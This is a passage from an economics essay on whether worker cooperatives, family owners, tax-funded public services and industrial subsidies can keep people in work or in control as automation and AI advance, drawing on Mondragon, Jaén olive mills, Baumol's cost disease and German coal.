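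That autumn Fagor asked for 170 million more, and Mondragon refused, according to NCEO's *Mondragon's Fagor Cooperative Declares Bankruptcy*. By then Fagor had debts of 800 million. The Local's *Manufacturing giant files for bankruptcy* (2013) reported that Mondragon did not believe even new money would secure the company's future. The sister cooperatives had kept paying for years, as a government might for a failing project, and stopped when another payment seemed unlikely to save Fagor.

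Arando and Arenaza Bengoa blame market conditions for most of the failure. But they also mention critics who think the support led Fagor's members to believe the firm was in no serious trouble, which is the soft budget constraint in a cooperative. Fagor was slow to cut capacity after buying Brandt, and it kept 65 to 70 per cent of its production in high-cost countries while competitors moved faster. A study based on 25 interviews, summarised in the University of the Basque Country's *Human resources policies influenced the failure of Fagor Electrodomésticos*, points to the firm's personnel policies and to absenteeism.

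When Fagor closed, 1,895 members lost their jobs and many also lost savings. Mondragon opened an employment office to find each of them an alternative, most often a job in another cooperative. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, reported that about 1,200 people were expected to move to other parts of the group. The office did not serve the roughly two thirds of Fagor's 5,630 workers worldwide who were not members.

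Redeployment worked because the other cooperatives still needed people. If a new technology reduced the need for workers in all of them at once, the group would have few places to send anyone. LagunAro, the group's welfare fund, spent 21.9 million euros on employment assistance in 2025 and had 177.6 million in reserve for it. The reserve would last about eight years at that rate, but less than one year if ten times as many members needed help.

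### Would members vote for the machine?

Members of a cooperative have reasons to want machines as well as to fear them. Suppose ten members earn 40 each a year, and a machine that costs 100 a year can do the work of four of them. An ordinary owner would buy it, save 160 in wages and gain 60 a year. The cooperative has several options.

| Decision | Income to share | Members | Income each |
|---|---|---|---|
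| No machine | 400 | 10 | 40 |
| Machine, and four members leave | 300 | 6 | 50 |
| Machine, and all stay with less work to do | 300 | 10 | 30 |
| Machine, and four members do new work worth 30 each | 420 | 10 | 42 |

Six members could vote the other four out and be better off. But if nobody knows which four would go, each member who votes for the machine risks their own job, and members may well refuse it. The choice is easy if four members are about to retire.

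In the last row, an ordinary owner would keep the four workers only if their new work were worth at least their wage of 40 each, while the cooperative gains from buying the machine and keeping everyone as long as that work is worth more than 25 each. Worker ownership can therefore lead a firm to have both more machines and more workers, provided there is useful work for them to do.

Refusing the machine becomes costly once rivals adopt it. If the price fell from 100 to 70, as in the earlier example, a cooperative that kept its old methods and had a wage bill of 70 would have to cut pay by more than 40 per cent, and few members would stay.

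Tax law can affect a cooperative's decision to automate. Pencavel and colleagues describe an Italian law of 1947 under which a cooperative's tax benefits depended on labour's share of its costs. A cooperative paid no tax if labour made up at least 60 per cent of its costs excluding raw materials, or 50 per cent from 1992. A cooperative that replaced too many members with machines could therefore lose the exemption.

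Workers have much less reason to welcome a machine when they own only a minority of the shares. If the ten workers together own 5 per cent of an ordinary company, their share of the gain of 60 is 3, while the four who are replaced lose 160 in wages. A 5 per cent stake also gives them no veto. About 14 million Americans had employee stock ownership plans in 2017, in which a trust holds shares in the employer for them, but according to Pencavel most such workers have no representative on the board.

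Small stakes may still make some difference to job security. Burdín cites a study by Park and colleagues, which found that US public companies were more likely to survive if their employees owned at least 5 per cent of the shares. Park and colleagues suggested that steadier employment might be the reason, but healthier companies could also be more willing to hand out shares.

### Worker voice and advanced technology

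Much of the evidence on worker power and automation concerns unions, works councils and other forms of employee representation in firms that workers don't own. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) used a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representation were more likely to use robots and advanced digital tools. This was true even where the representatives had influence over dismissals, although employers often expect such bodies to obstruct new technology. An earlier version, *Robots and Worker Voice* (2020), found a similar association for AI software that analyses data.

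This could mean that modern, well-run firms tend to have both. Belloc and colleagues therefore used an Italian rule that gives workers the right to set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees, and compared firms just above and just below that threshold. Representation raised purchases of advanced digital tools by 6 percentage points and had no significant effect on purchases of robots. Firms with representation also did more training. Hiring, departures and total employment showed no sign of change.

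Those results varied with the method and the type of technology. They also describe firms with about 15 employees, so they are better evidence that worker voice doesn't block technology than that it speeds adoption. A German study that Belloc and colleagues cite found that works councils reduced the use of digital technology, except in plants where many jobs were physically demanding. It makes sense that workers would welcome a robot that lifts heavy parts and object to software that does the part of the job they like. Another German study found that robots displaced fewer workers where unions were strong, because firms retrained people and gave them different tasks.

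These findings may not apply to cooperatives, because a works council bargains over a machine whose profits go to shareholders, while a cooperative's members keep the profits and bear the losses. The survey also predates generative AI, which can take over a much wider range of tasks than the software of 2019 could.

Mondragon, at least, has not tried to avoid automation. Some of its cooperatives make industrial robots and automated production lines for other companies. The group invested more than 1.8 billion euros over five years in innovation, competitiveness and new technology, according to Orain's *Mondragon Corporation sales increased to 11,322 million euros in 2025* (2026), and it reported 1,346 new jobs in 2025. Those jobs may have come from growth in sales or new lines of business, so they do not prove that Mondragon automates without replacing workers.

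Worker ownership seems better suited to keeping people in control than to keeping them in most of the jobs. In the plywood cooperatives, the members decided what to make and how much, and some hired managers resigned because the members kept challenging them. Members who can overrule a manager could in principle overrule a program that does the manager's work, if they still understand the business well enough. But a cooperative that never dismisses anyone can still replace each retiring member with a machine, which gives each remaining member a larger share. After thirty years, six owners could still control the firm while machines run it.

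## How much profit will family owners give up to keep control?

A family that owns all of a company can run it for generations without answering to outside shareholders or holding a vote among its workers. *Working in Family Firms* (Bassanini, Breda and colleagues, 2013) cites estimates that families own 28 per cent of medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, 37 per cent in Germany, 46 per cent in the United Kingdom and 56 per cent in France.

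Besides income, families may want non-financial value from owning a firm, such as control, identity and succession. This value is called socioemotional wealth. A family that sells its firm gets money but loses the authority to make decisions, jobs for its relatives and a business to leave to its children. *Socioemotional Wealth and Business Risks in Family-controlled Firms* (Gomez-Mejia, Haynes and colleagues, 2007), the founding study of the idea, argues that families will put the firm itself at risk to avoid such a loss.

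### The olive mills of Jaén

Gomez-Mejia and colleagues used government registries of every olive oil mill in the Spanish province of Jaén from 1944 to 1998. Families owned 1,237 of the mills at some point, and any of them could have joined a cooperative.

Cooperatives offered good financial terms. A cooperative guaranteed its members a price per ton of olives, sold the oil for them and helped them borrow. Under the most recent rules, it paid no tax for its first ten years and half the usual rate after that. Members paid about six euros a ton towards its running costs, and it could rarely refuse an applicant.

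In return, the family gave up the mill for good. The mill lost its name, and the owners nearly always sold their equipment to the cooperative. They then had one vote among about 100 members, and inspectors checked that they followed the cooperative's instructions.

Very few families accepted. By these estimates, a family mill was about 99 per cent less likely to join at any given time than a mill with other owners. Mills still run by their founders joined at less than 1 per cent of the rate of non-family mills, those run by the founder's relatives at about 2.5 per cent, and those where the relatives had hired a manager at about 4 per cent. Families also became more reluctant to join when their sales were worsening.

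A mill that stayed in family hands had nearly twice the risk of failure of one that had joined a cooperative, and it sold fewer olives than comparable mills.

The registries recorded tonnage but not earnings, so the study cannot show how much profit the families gave up. The cooperatives were also much larger than the mills and received subsidies, which would lower any member's risk of failure. Families that stayed out therefore declined protection partly funded by taxpayers. Their motives are also inferred, because the registries do not record why an owner stayed out, and some may have distrusted the cooperative.

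Gomez-Mejia and colleagues suggest that weak family firms last because relatives work for less than the market wage and lend the firm their savings. In the survival condition, the low wages reduce the firm's costs and the loans are a form of support.

### Founders, heirs and hired managers

Firms run by their founders tend to do well. Sraer and Thesmar (2006), in *Performance and Behavior of Family Firms*, cite American research that put the founder's contribution at 2 to 3 percentage points of return on assets. Among companies listed on the French stock market between 1994 and 2000, they found that founder-run firms earned about 2 points more than widely held companies of similar size, age and industry.

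More surprisingly, French firms run by the founder's descendants did just as well. Most North American studies have found the opposite. It is hard to tell from such comparisons whether heirs manage well or badly, because a family may pass a thriving firm to a child and bring in an outsider when the firm is in trouble. Sraer and Thesmar compared firms before and after a handover and found no difference between heirs and hired managers, but they had only 30 handovers to heirs and 21 to outsiders.

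Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006), in *Inside the Family Firm*, found a better test in Denmark. The sex of a chief executive's first child is a matter of chance and should not affect the firm's profits directly, but it does affect who takes over. In a 2005 draft covering 9,511 successions, they reported that a relative took over in 35.7 per cent of cases when the first child was a boy and 28.6 per cent when it was a girl. If firms do worse after the departure of a head whose first child was a boy, the likely reason is that more of them have a relative in charge.

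Choosing a relative as successor lowered the operating return on assets by at least 4 percentage points. The drop was largest in fast-growing industries, in larger firms and where the workforce was highly skilled. The estimate strictly applies only to families whose choice depended on whether their first child was a son, perhaps 7 in every 100. Other families may choose their heirs more carefully.

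Part of the problem may be that many heirs have little experience outside the family firm. In a 2024 draft of *Underperformance in Family Successions*, Kustec, Ostergaard and Sasson reported that 45 per cent of family successors had never worked full-time anywhere else. In the 2025 version, Kustec and colleagues found that these successors underperformed, while relatives with outside experience did as well as professional managers. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen, cited in the Danish draft, also found that firms managed by a first-born son tended to have poorer management practices.

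The Danish result is the stronger evidence on how an heir affects a firm's profits, but the French one shows that a family firm run by an heir can still earn more than its rivals.

### Do families accept low returns or merely earn them?

A family that appoints a weak heir may believe it has picked the best candidate. It then earns a low return it never agreed to accept, and it may hire a manager or sell the firm once it sees the results. A family that knowingly and willingly gives up profit to keep control shields the firm much more reliably from pressure to be profitable.

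The olive mills are good evidence that owners willingly accepted lower profit, because most of them lived in small farming towns where everybody knew what the cooperative offered. The Danish evidence is less clear. A chief executive with three children was 7.4 percentage points more likely to hand over to a relative than one with a single child. Relatives took over in 33.7 per cent of cases where the departing head had married once, but in only 24.6 per cent where the head had married more than once. The number of children or marriages has little to do with what the company needs, so families were evidently not choosing on business grounds alone. But parents can also overrate their children, and we can't tell from these figures whether they chose relatives out of devotion or poor judgement.

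Family owners may also become less willing to give up profit over time. A cousin who owns a tenth of the shares and has never worked in the business has less reason than its founder to accept a low dividend. The mills with hired managers seldom joined cooperatives, but they did so at about five times the rate of those still run by their founders.

### Who pays for steadier jobs?

Bassanini and colleagues found that the dismissal rate in France was 28 per cent lower in family firms than in other firms, after adjusting for size, industry and type of worker. They combined social security records, data on hiring and departures, and a 2004 survey of workplaces with at least 20 employees. Resignations, retirements and expired contracts did not make up the difference. When family firms shrank, they relied more on reduced hiring and less on dismissals than other firms did. An earlier version of the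 study (Bassanini and colleagues, 2010) also found that workers in family firms felt less at risk of losing their jobs.

Average pay was also about 20 per cent lower in family firms, mostly because they employed different people in different industries. The gap between similar workers in similar workplaces was 2.4 per cent. When a firm passed into family ownership, average pay fell by about 5 per cent, partly because better-paid staff left. Those who stayed also ended up earning about 3 per cent less than they otherwise would have. When a family sold its firm, pay rose by a similar amount.

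The extra security is expensive for the workers. A family firm with 1,000 employees dismisses about six fewer people a year. If all its employees earned the same, paying them 2.4 per cent less would save the firm 24 salaries a year, or four for each dismissal avoided. Other differences between the firms may explain some of the pay gap, but Bassanini and colleagues conclude that a trade of pay for security accounts for a substantial part of the pattern.

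Sraer and Thesmar found something similar in larger, listed companies. Heirs' companies paid 4 to 5 per cent less than widely held companies for staff of similar skill, age and experience. Low wages, including the effect of employing cheaper kinds of staff, added 2.7 percentage points to their return on assets. That was more than their whole advantage of 2.2 points, so the heirs were not giving up profit to protect jobs.

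When sales in an industry fell by 10 per cent, employment at heir-run firms fell by 2 to 3 percentage points less than at comparable widely held companies. Sraer and Thesmar suggest that workers accept lower pay because they trust a family to keep its promises in bad times. But sales at heir-run firms also fell less, by nearly the same margin, so many of these firms may have had little need to dismiss anyone. Such promises would be harder to keep if sales held up and a machine could do the work.

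### Would a family buy the machines?

The older evidence suggests that family firms are slow to adopt new technology. In the 2004 French survey, they used computers, the internet and new management practices less than other firms, although they were also smaller on average. Gomez-Mejia and colleagues cite research showing that listed Canadian companies controlled by heirs spent less on research and development than others of the same size, age and industry.

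Only 2 per cent of family olive mills used centrifuges to extract the oil, compared with 20 per cent of other mills, and the family mills had less than half as much machine power per worker. But most of the family mills' records date from before 1975, while about half of the other mills' records are later, so much of the gap may reflect the spread of machinery over time.

Some family firms have done well with fewer machines. Sraer and Thesmar found that French family firms with hired chief executives had nearly 30 per cent less capital per worker than other firms. Their workers were younger and less skilled, and each produced about 20 per cent less, but the firms still earned a higher return on assets than widely held companies. This kind of human-run business pays for itself, but depends on labour being cheap compared with machines.

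A family may be slow to automate because it wants to avoid risk, rather than to protect its workers. Gomez-Mejia and colleagues found that family mills avoided choices that would make their results more variable, even when sales were disappointing. A firm already at risk of failure has good reason not to try an untested method, but that reason disappears once rivals have shown that the method works. Families also differ in how much risk they will accept. *Are family owners willing to risk “rocking the boat”?* (Gómez-Mejía, Chirico and colleagues, 2025) links an owner's appetite for risk to whether they see the world as fixed or open to change.

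AI could even appeal to families that want to keep control. The olive mill owners refused to answer to other people, namely a board, an assembly and a team of inspectors. Software that plans production or sets prices has no vote and cannot inherit shares. A family might use it instead of hiring outside executives, so a wish for family control could lead to fewer human managers.

### Companies without heirs

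Some founders avoid the problem of heirs who might want to sell by giving the company to a foundation. Nobody at the foundation can keep the proceeds of a sale. A charitable foundation owns about 94 per cent of the German engineering group Bosch, although a separate trust holds most of the votes. The Carl Zeiss Foundation, which dates from 1889, owns the optics company Zeiss outright. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls most of the votes in the publicly traded Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk.

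A 2018 study of Danish companies by Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that those owned by foundations borrowed less, changed managers less often and survived longer than others. Foundation ownership may explain only part of the difference, since founders usually give away companies that are already successful. A long-lived company can still cut thousands of jobs, as Bosch and Novo Nordisk each did in 2025. And even if the foundation is patient, the other investors in a listed company such as Novo Nordisk still expect an ordinary return.

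### What an heir leaves for everyone else

Like the patient owner in the earlier example, families and foundations can give up no more than their profit. A family may already be giving up part of it by putting a relative in charge. If the ordinary return is again 8 per cent of capital and the heir lowers it by 4 points, as in Denmark, the family has 4 points left to give up.

| Capital for every 100 of sales | Ordinary profit | Cost of the heir | Left to give up |
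|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 300 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

Under the earlier assumption, keeping people in charge of decisions might cost 3 or 4 percent of sales. The firm in the middle row could just afford both the heir and the overseers if the family took almost nothing for itself. The firm in the top row, where people do most of the work, could not afford both even then.

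Relatives can raise the limit by working for low pay or lending their savings, but only until the savings run out or the children find better jobs. An exceptionally profitable firm can give up more for as long as its advantage lasts. If a family cared as much about its workers' jobs as about its own child's, it could also hire a better manager and spend the 4 this saved on keeping the workers.

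## Can taxes keep paying for services that depend on human labour?

A government that wants to keep people in work can draw on the income of a whole country, while a family can give up only its own profit. Governments spend much of what they raise on services that people provide to other people. In the EU in 2023, employees' pay made up 78 per cent of value added (the value of output minus bought-in goods and services) in public administration, defence, education, health and social work, compared with 46 per cent in all other industries (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026, *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*).

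Services that depend on human labour tend to become more expensive relative to other things as the rest of the economy becomes more productive. Economists call this the cost disease, and it can happen even if everyone involved does their job well.

### From the string quartet to the school

A half-hour string quartet takes four musicians half an hour to play, as it did two hundred years ago. Musicians' pay has risen anyway, because they would otherwise take better-paid work elsewhere, so each performance costs more. William Baumol and William Bowen described this problem in *Performing Arts* (1966), a study of why theatres and orchestras were always short of money. Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) extended the argument to schools, hospitals and police forces.

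Baumol distinguished goods and services by whether buyers want the labour itself. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of work went into it, so the factory can keep cutting those hours. In teaching, the hours are a large part of what parents want, and parents take small classes as a sign of quality. Baumol thought this difference was a matter of degree, but that it set a fairly firm limit on productivity in some services.

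The model has two sectors. An hour's work in teaching always produces the same amount, a. In industry it produces b at first, and this grows at a rate r. Both sectors pay the same wage, which starts at W and rises with industrial productivity. After t years,

cost of a unit of teaching = W × e^(rt) ÷ a

cost of a unit of industrial goods = W ÷ b

Higher productivity offsets higher wages in industry but not in teaching, so the relative cost of teaching rises at the same rate as industrial productivity. If that rate is 2 per cent a year, the relative cost doubles in 35 years and quadruples in 70. Baumol thought this explained why reforming mayors, who took office expecting to fund services by cutting waste and corruption, so often failed to find enough money.

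Some services shrink as they become more expensive. Baumol mentions stately homes, hand-made furniture and clothes made to measure. Others survive on donations or pass to amateurs. If people want a service to grow in step with everything else, a growing share of them has to work in it. Suppose 20 of every 100 workers are teachers paid out of taxes, and the other 80 make goods.

| | At the start | After 35 years | After 70 years |
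|---|---|---|---|
| Output per industrial worker | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Teachers | 20 | 33 | 50 |
| Goods produced | 80 | 133 | 200 |
| Tax needed, as a share of income | 20% | 33% | 50% |

If the country had kept 20 teachers, the tax would have stayed at 20 per cent, because teachers' pay would have risen in line with everyone else's income. In this model, the tax rate rises because people want more teaching as they get richer, and more teaching requires more teachers.

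### Affordable, but only with higher taxes

Baumol later argued, in *The Cost Disease* (2012), that a society whose productivity is rising can afford the bill. The table supports him. After 70 years, people have two and a half times as many goods as at the start, even after paying for two and a half times as much teaching.

But this requires a tax rate of 50 per cent, which voters may well refuse to accept. People feel they have earned a pay rise but see a tax rise as the government's doing. Parents also see that a lesson costs four times as much as it used to, though their children get no more teaching. Bastani and colleagues cite work by Torben Andersen and Claus Kreiner which shows that a government could adjust income tax to preserve public services without making any household worse off, although average tax rates would still have to rise at every level of income.

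Competition between places makes it harder to keep funding these services through taxes. Baumol pointed out that a city which keeps raising its taxes will eventually drive away the people and businesses that pay them, and concluded that American cities would need federal money. National governments have more room to raise taxes, but companies and rich people can leave countries too.

### How well the theory has held up

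The broadest test is William Nordhaus's *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), which used data on American industries from 1948 to 2001. In industries with slow productivity growth, relative prices rose, as Baumol predicted, and relative output fell. The shift of spending towards these industries also slowed productivity growth in the whole economy.

Jochen Hartwig (2008) found that health care spending in 19 rich countries grew faster when wages rose more than productivity. Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok, in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (2019), concluded that the cost disease best explains the rising prices of health care and education in the United States.

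All these tests depend on measures of productivity, which are poor for public services. A state school doesn't sell its teaching, so national accounts value its output at what it costs to run. Where statisticians also use inputs to measure how much a service has grown, its measured productivity cannot rise, even if teaching improves. An operation that lets the patient walk the next day may count the same as an older one that required two weeks in bed. Some of the apparent rise in cost is therefore a rise in quality.

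Baumol was also wrong about some services. In 1967 he put retailing among those that could not keep raising their productivity, despite supermarkets and self-service. By 2003, Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth had announced that American services were cured of "Baumol's disease", partly because of gains in retail and wholesale trade. A service that seems unable to become more productive may do so once somebody finds another way to provide it. Recordings, for example, let millions of people hear a quartet without it having to play any faster.

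The cost disease seems real, but other things raise costs too. American public schools had about 27 pupils per teacher in 1955 and about 16 in 2015. That is nearly 70 per cent more teachers per pupil, which would raise spending per pupil even if teachers' pay stayed the same. Medical costs also rise because new treatments are expensive and insured patients have little reason to ask the price. A government that blames the cost disease for every increase will miss some it could limit.

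### While industry still needs people

AI could make the cost disease worse. If it raises productivity faster in industry than in care or teaching, and industry still has to compete for workers, wages will rise and human services will become more expensive. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that, within individual tasks in the United States, capital productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity.

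Bastani and colleagues estimate how this might affect public budgets in the EU. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5 per cent of tasks in the market economy and 2.5 per cent in public services, at an initial saving of 20 per cent on each task. Output grows by 12 per cent and wages by 2.8 per cent. If public services expand as people would want, they grow by 11 per cent and the government's deficit rises by 0.87 per cent of value added. That rise is about two thirds of the extra cost the European Commission expects from an ageing population between 2022 and 2070.

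The cost disease accounts for only about a tenth of that increase. The rest comes from the tax system. European governments take about 37 per cent of labour income and 20 per cent of capital income, and in this scenario capital income grows by 23 per cent, so tax revenue rises more slowly than the economy. A comment on Baumol's article, also called *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1972), had similarly argued that cities' finances would get worse if their tax revenue grew more slowly than incomes.

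If the government instead holds services at their present level, the deficit falls by 1.54 per cent of value added. Services could grow by 7.3 per cent with no change in the deficit. So the government could pay for more teachers and nurses, though not as many as people would want.

These results assume that Europeans own the new machines. If foreign investors finance all the added capital, much of the income leaves the country, and the effect depends on where governments tax it.

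| Source of the new capital | Change in deficit if services follow demand | Change in deficit if services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic owners | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Foreign owners, taxed where the capital is used | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Foreign owners, taxed where they live | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| No new capital available | +0.47 | −0.34 |

The third row looks the most worrying for European governments, since foreign companies may well own the AI systems that take over the work. A government's deficit would then grow even if it added no services. In the last row, wages fall by 9 or 10 per cent because displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs while machines are scarce.

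Bastani and colleagues present these as scenarios, not forecasts. They assume that everyone who loses a job finds another, so the model leaves out unemployment benefits and lost income tax, which would make the deficits larger. But they also hold cash benefits such as pensions constant as a share of the economy. If benefits rose only with consumer prices, their share would fall by about 2 points, more than enough to cover the 0.87. A government could therefore keep its nurses by letting pensions grow more slowly than the economy, though that would also be hard to ask of voters.

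### When industry no longer needs people

Wages follow productivity only while employers need workers. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows when this could stop. The result depends on σ, which measures how easily AI can replace human work, and α, the share of income that goes to other kinds of capital. More AI lowers labour's share of income if σ is above 1, but it lowers wages only if σ is above 1/α. If α is one third, more AI raises wages but lowers labour's share when σ is between 1 and 3, and it lowers both when σ is above 3.

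In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models a long run in which computers can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. There, a worker's pay settles at or below the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. If a year of teaching takes 50,000 dollars' worth of computing, a teacher earns at most 50,000 dollars, however rich the country becomes. Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than today but to stop growing with the economy, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

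This would end the cost disease. Teachers and nurses would become cheap relative to national income. Their pay could not exceed the cost of the machine alternative, so a school that kept its teachers would have no extra cost to cover unless the government kept paying salaries above that level, which teachers' unions would presumably demand.

People may pay extra to have a human do the work. Restrepo replies that enough computing power can make up for any lack of a human touch, and he asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor. His argument is persuasive for diagnosis, but less so where people want a person's presence, as in Baumol's concert hall or at the bedside of someone who is dying. A machine cannot supply that presence at any price, so his argument puts no limit on what people would pay for it.

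The result also depends on computers being able to do all the essential work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential physical task still needs people, labour can keep a constant share of income. Wages would then keep rising with output, and the cost disease would continue. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of these essential tasks, or "weak links", so governments may face rising wages for some time before then.

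### Who would pay the teachers?

Even if teachers' wages fall, a tax on wages may no longer raise enough to pay them. In the country with 80 industrial workers and 20 teachers, a 20 per cent tax on wages pays for the teachers. If every wage halves, the tax revenue and the cost of the teachers both halve, so the budget still balances. But if 60 of the industrial workers lose their jobs, only 40 people still earn wages. The same tax then pays for only 8 teachers. Keeping all 20 would take a tax of 50 per cent, with nothing left over for the unemployed.

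A wage tax can therefore work much better with low wages than with mass unemployment. In Restrepo's model, everyone can still find work at some wage, so the tax could keep paying for the same number of teachers, but not for much else. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, prove that the most a government can raise from labour, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share approaches one. If wages are 2 per cent of output, for example, even taking all of them would raise only 2 per cent of output.

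Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption instead. Someone who lives on dividends pays a sales tax just as a worker does, and the tax does not discourage saving if its rate stays constant. They would tax AI services only when consumers buy them, because taxing the machines that businesses use would discourage investment. They also suggest that governments buy stakes in AI companies through public investment funds while the companies' future value is still uncertain.

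A consumption tax misses owners who live abroad, because they spend their money there too. The European figures show this weakness. A small country without AI companies of its own could have teachers who are cheap to hire but also owe money to rich foreign creditors and have very little to tax. It would have to tax capital where companies use it, as in the second row of the earlier table, and the companies might move away.

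Looking further ahead, Korinek and Lockwood imagine AI systems that use most of their output to build more of themselves, so little of it reaches human consumers. They compare taxing these systems to harvesting a forest, because taking too much now leaves less to take later. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax on this AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 per cent. Even a small tax could pay for many teachers if the capital were large enough, but a government that relied on it would have less need of its citizens' work.

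### Are these services staying human-run?

People still do most of the work in Europe's public services, judging by pay. Bastani and colleagues treat pay's 78 per cent share as a sign that people do 78 per cent of the tasks, compared with 46 per cent in the market economy. They also cite Swedish research finding that AI has less potential to raise efficiency in welfare services than elsewhere, though the gap narrowed between 2013 and 2022.

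Pay's share of value added could be slow to show a change, however. If a council buys a robot, its capital costs rise and the pay share falls. If it dismisses half its clerks and subscribes to an AI service, value added excludes the subscription because it is a bought-in service. Pay could remain at 78 per cent of a much smaller total. The number of staff per pupil, patient or benefit claim would be a better guide.

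So far, staff seem to be using AI mainly as an aid. About 36 per cent of teachers in the OECD's 2024 international survey said they had used AI in their work. In a British government trial late that year, 20,000 officials used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day.

A government that wants to keep people in these jobs also has a budgetary reason to prefer AI that helps them over AI that replaces them. In the model by Bastani and colleagues, AI that makes public employees more productive reduces the deficit whether services expand or stay fixed, while AI that replaces them reduces it only if services stay fixed. If services follow demand, the deficit is 0.92 per cent of value added when the public sector automates as fast as the market economy, compared with 0.83 per cent when it does not automate at all. Citizens get more services for the money, but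 the extra income goes to the owners of the machines, whom governments tax lightly.

Yet governments can also use helpful software to reduce staff. Twenty-six minutes is about 6 per cent of a working day. A finance minister can let officials keep that time, which they may use to deal with more cases or check their decisions more carefully. Alternatively, the minister can leave posts empty when officials retire, until staff numbers have fallen by 6 per cent. The second choice will be tempting when tax revenue is falling behind the economy.

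## What do decades of subsidy and trade protection preserve?

Most of what a government spends on a school pays for teachers. When it protects farms, mines or shipyards, it usually pays for a product or the use of land, and the payments can continue after most of the workers have gone.

### How protection covers a cost gap

Suppose a country buys 10 million shirts a year, whether the price is 70 or 100. Foreign factories sell shirts for 70 each, while the home factories make them for 100 and would close without help. A tariff of 30 raises the price of imports to 100, so the home factories can sell 6 million shirts and employ 3,000 people.

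A quota, which limits the number of imports, can raise the price as much as a tariff. The treasury then collects no tariff, and whoever holds the right to sell the imports, often the foreign exporter, keeps the price difference. A subsidy of 30 per domestically made shirt leaves the price at 70, and taxpayers pay for it.

| Millions a year, except the last row | Tariff | Quota | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
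| Extra cost to buyers | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Effect on the treasury | +120 | 0 | −180 |
| Help to home factories | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Gain to foreign exporters | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Net cost to buyers and taxpayers | 180 | 300 | 180 |
| Net cost per job | 60,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |

If the workers earn 40,000 each, it would be cheaper to pay them their full wages to stay at home. Published estimates of the cost per job often count only what buyers pay. That method would put the tariff's cost at 100,000 per job because it doesn't subtract the 120 million the treasury collects.

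Now suppose new machines let the home factories make the same shirts with 1,500 workers. Imports still set the price at 100, so the factories keep whatever they save. They still get 180 million in help, and the net cost per job under the tariff doubles to 120,000. The tariff protects the factories from foreign rivals but gives them no reason to keep workers.

### Why the support lasts

Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If 10 million people buy one shirt each, the tariff costs each of them 30 a year. Hardly anyone would campaign to save 30, especially since people who did nothing would save it too. The factory owners, the workers and their town have far more at stake, and there are few enough of them to organise.

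A surprising amount of government support goes to declining industries, even though growing industries have owners and workers too. *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* (Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud, 2007) explains this by whether new competitors erode the gains from support. Suppose a new mine must earn 20 a tonne above its running costs to repay the expense of digging it. In a declining industry, old mines earn only 5, so nobody would open another, but the old ones keep operating because the digging is already paid for. A subsidy of 10 a tonne raises their earnings to 15, which is still too little to attract new mines, so the old mines keep the whole subsidy. In a growing industry, where mines already earn about 20, the same subsidy would attract new mines until competition had removed most of the gain. Owners in declining industries therefore have more reason to lobby.

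If this argument is right, an industry can keep winning support while its workforce disappears, because the argument does not depend on how many people the old mines employ.

### German coal: rising subsidies and vanishing jobs

German hard coal began to lose ground to imports in 1958. Public support averaged 375 million euros a year between 1959 and 1968 and almost 5.5 billion a year between 1989 and 1998, according to *Eine Streitschrift zu den Argumentationslinien des Gesamtverbandes des deutschen Steinkohlenbergbaus* (Frondel, Kambeck and Schmidt, 2006), a polemic against the coal producers' association. Support peaked at 6.7 billion in 1996 and totalled 128 billion by 2005. From the early 1990s, imported coal cost about a third as much as German coal.

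The industry employed about 600,000 people in the 1950s. Umweltbundesamt (2021), the German environment agency, counts 133,498 in 1990 and 38,528 in 2005. The mines were selling much less coal, and they also needed fewer people to dig each tonne. A worker in the Ruhr mines produced about 310 tonnes a year in 1957, and German mines produced more than 600 tonnes per worker by the mid-2000s. Even if sales had stayed the same, that increase in output per worker would have halved the workforce.

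Fischer (2024), in *Industrial Policy in Declining Industries*, used production records from individual mines to study a subsidy for closing mines. The subsidy raised productivity, partly because unproductive mines shut and partly because firms invested some of the money in machinery at the mines they kept open.

In 1995, Neu's *Subventionen ohne Ende* put direct production subsidies for German hard coal at about 100,000 Deutschmarks per worker a year, well above what the worker earned. The cost was similar ten years later. *Hard Coal Subsidies*, by Frondel, Kambeck and Schmidt, puts total support for 2005 at 2.7 billion euros, or about 70,000 euros per worker.

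Economists who modelled the end of Germany's coal industry estimated that losing a mining job costs a worker about 155,000 euros on average. A little over two years of subsidy at the 2005 rate would have covered that loss.

The coal association also argued that domestic coal protected Germany against supply interruptions. Neu calculated that a stockpile would provide similar security for a tenth of the money. Frondel and colleagues compared the policy to insurance with a premium higher than the value of the insured object. The association also claimed that the subsidies generated economic activity worth 60 per cent more than they cost. Frondel and colleagues replied that digging up a sound road and filling it in again would also create business for suppliers.

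The regional argument for the subsidies is stronger. If the mines had closed suddenly, thousands of miners in the same few towns would have struggled to find work at the same time. The slow decline gave many of them time to retire. In 2007 the federal government, two states, the mining company and the union agreed to end subsidised mining by 2018. Only 4,125 people still worked in the industry when it closed. According to the German broadcaster DW, unemployment at the time was about 6.3 per cent in Bottrop, the site of one of the last mines, compared with roughly 5 per cent nationally.

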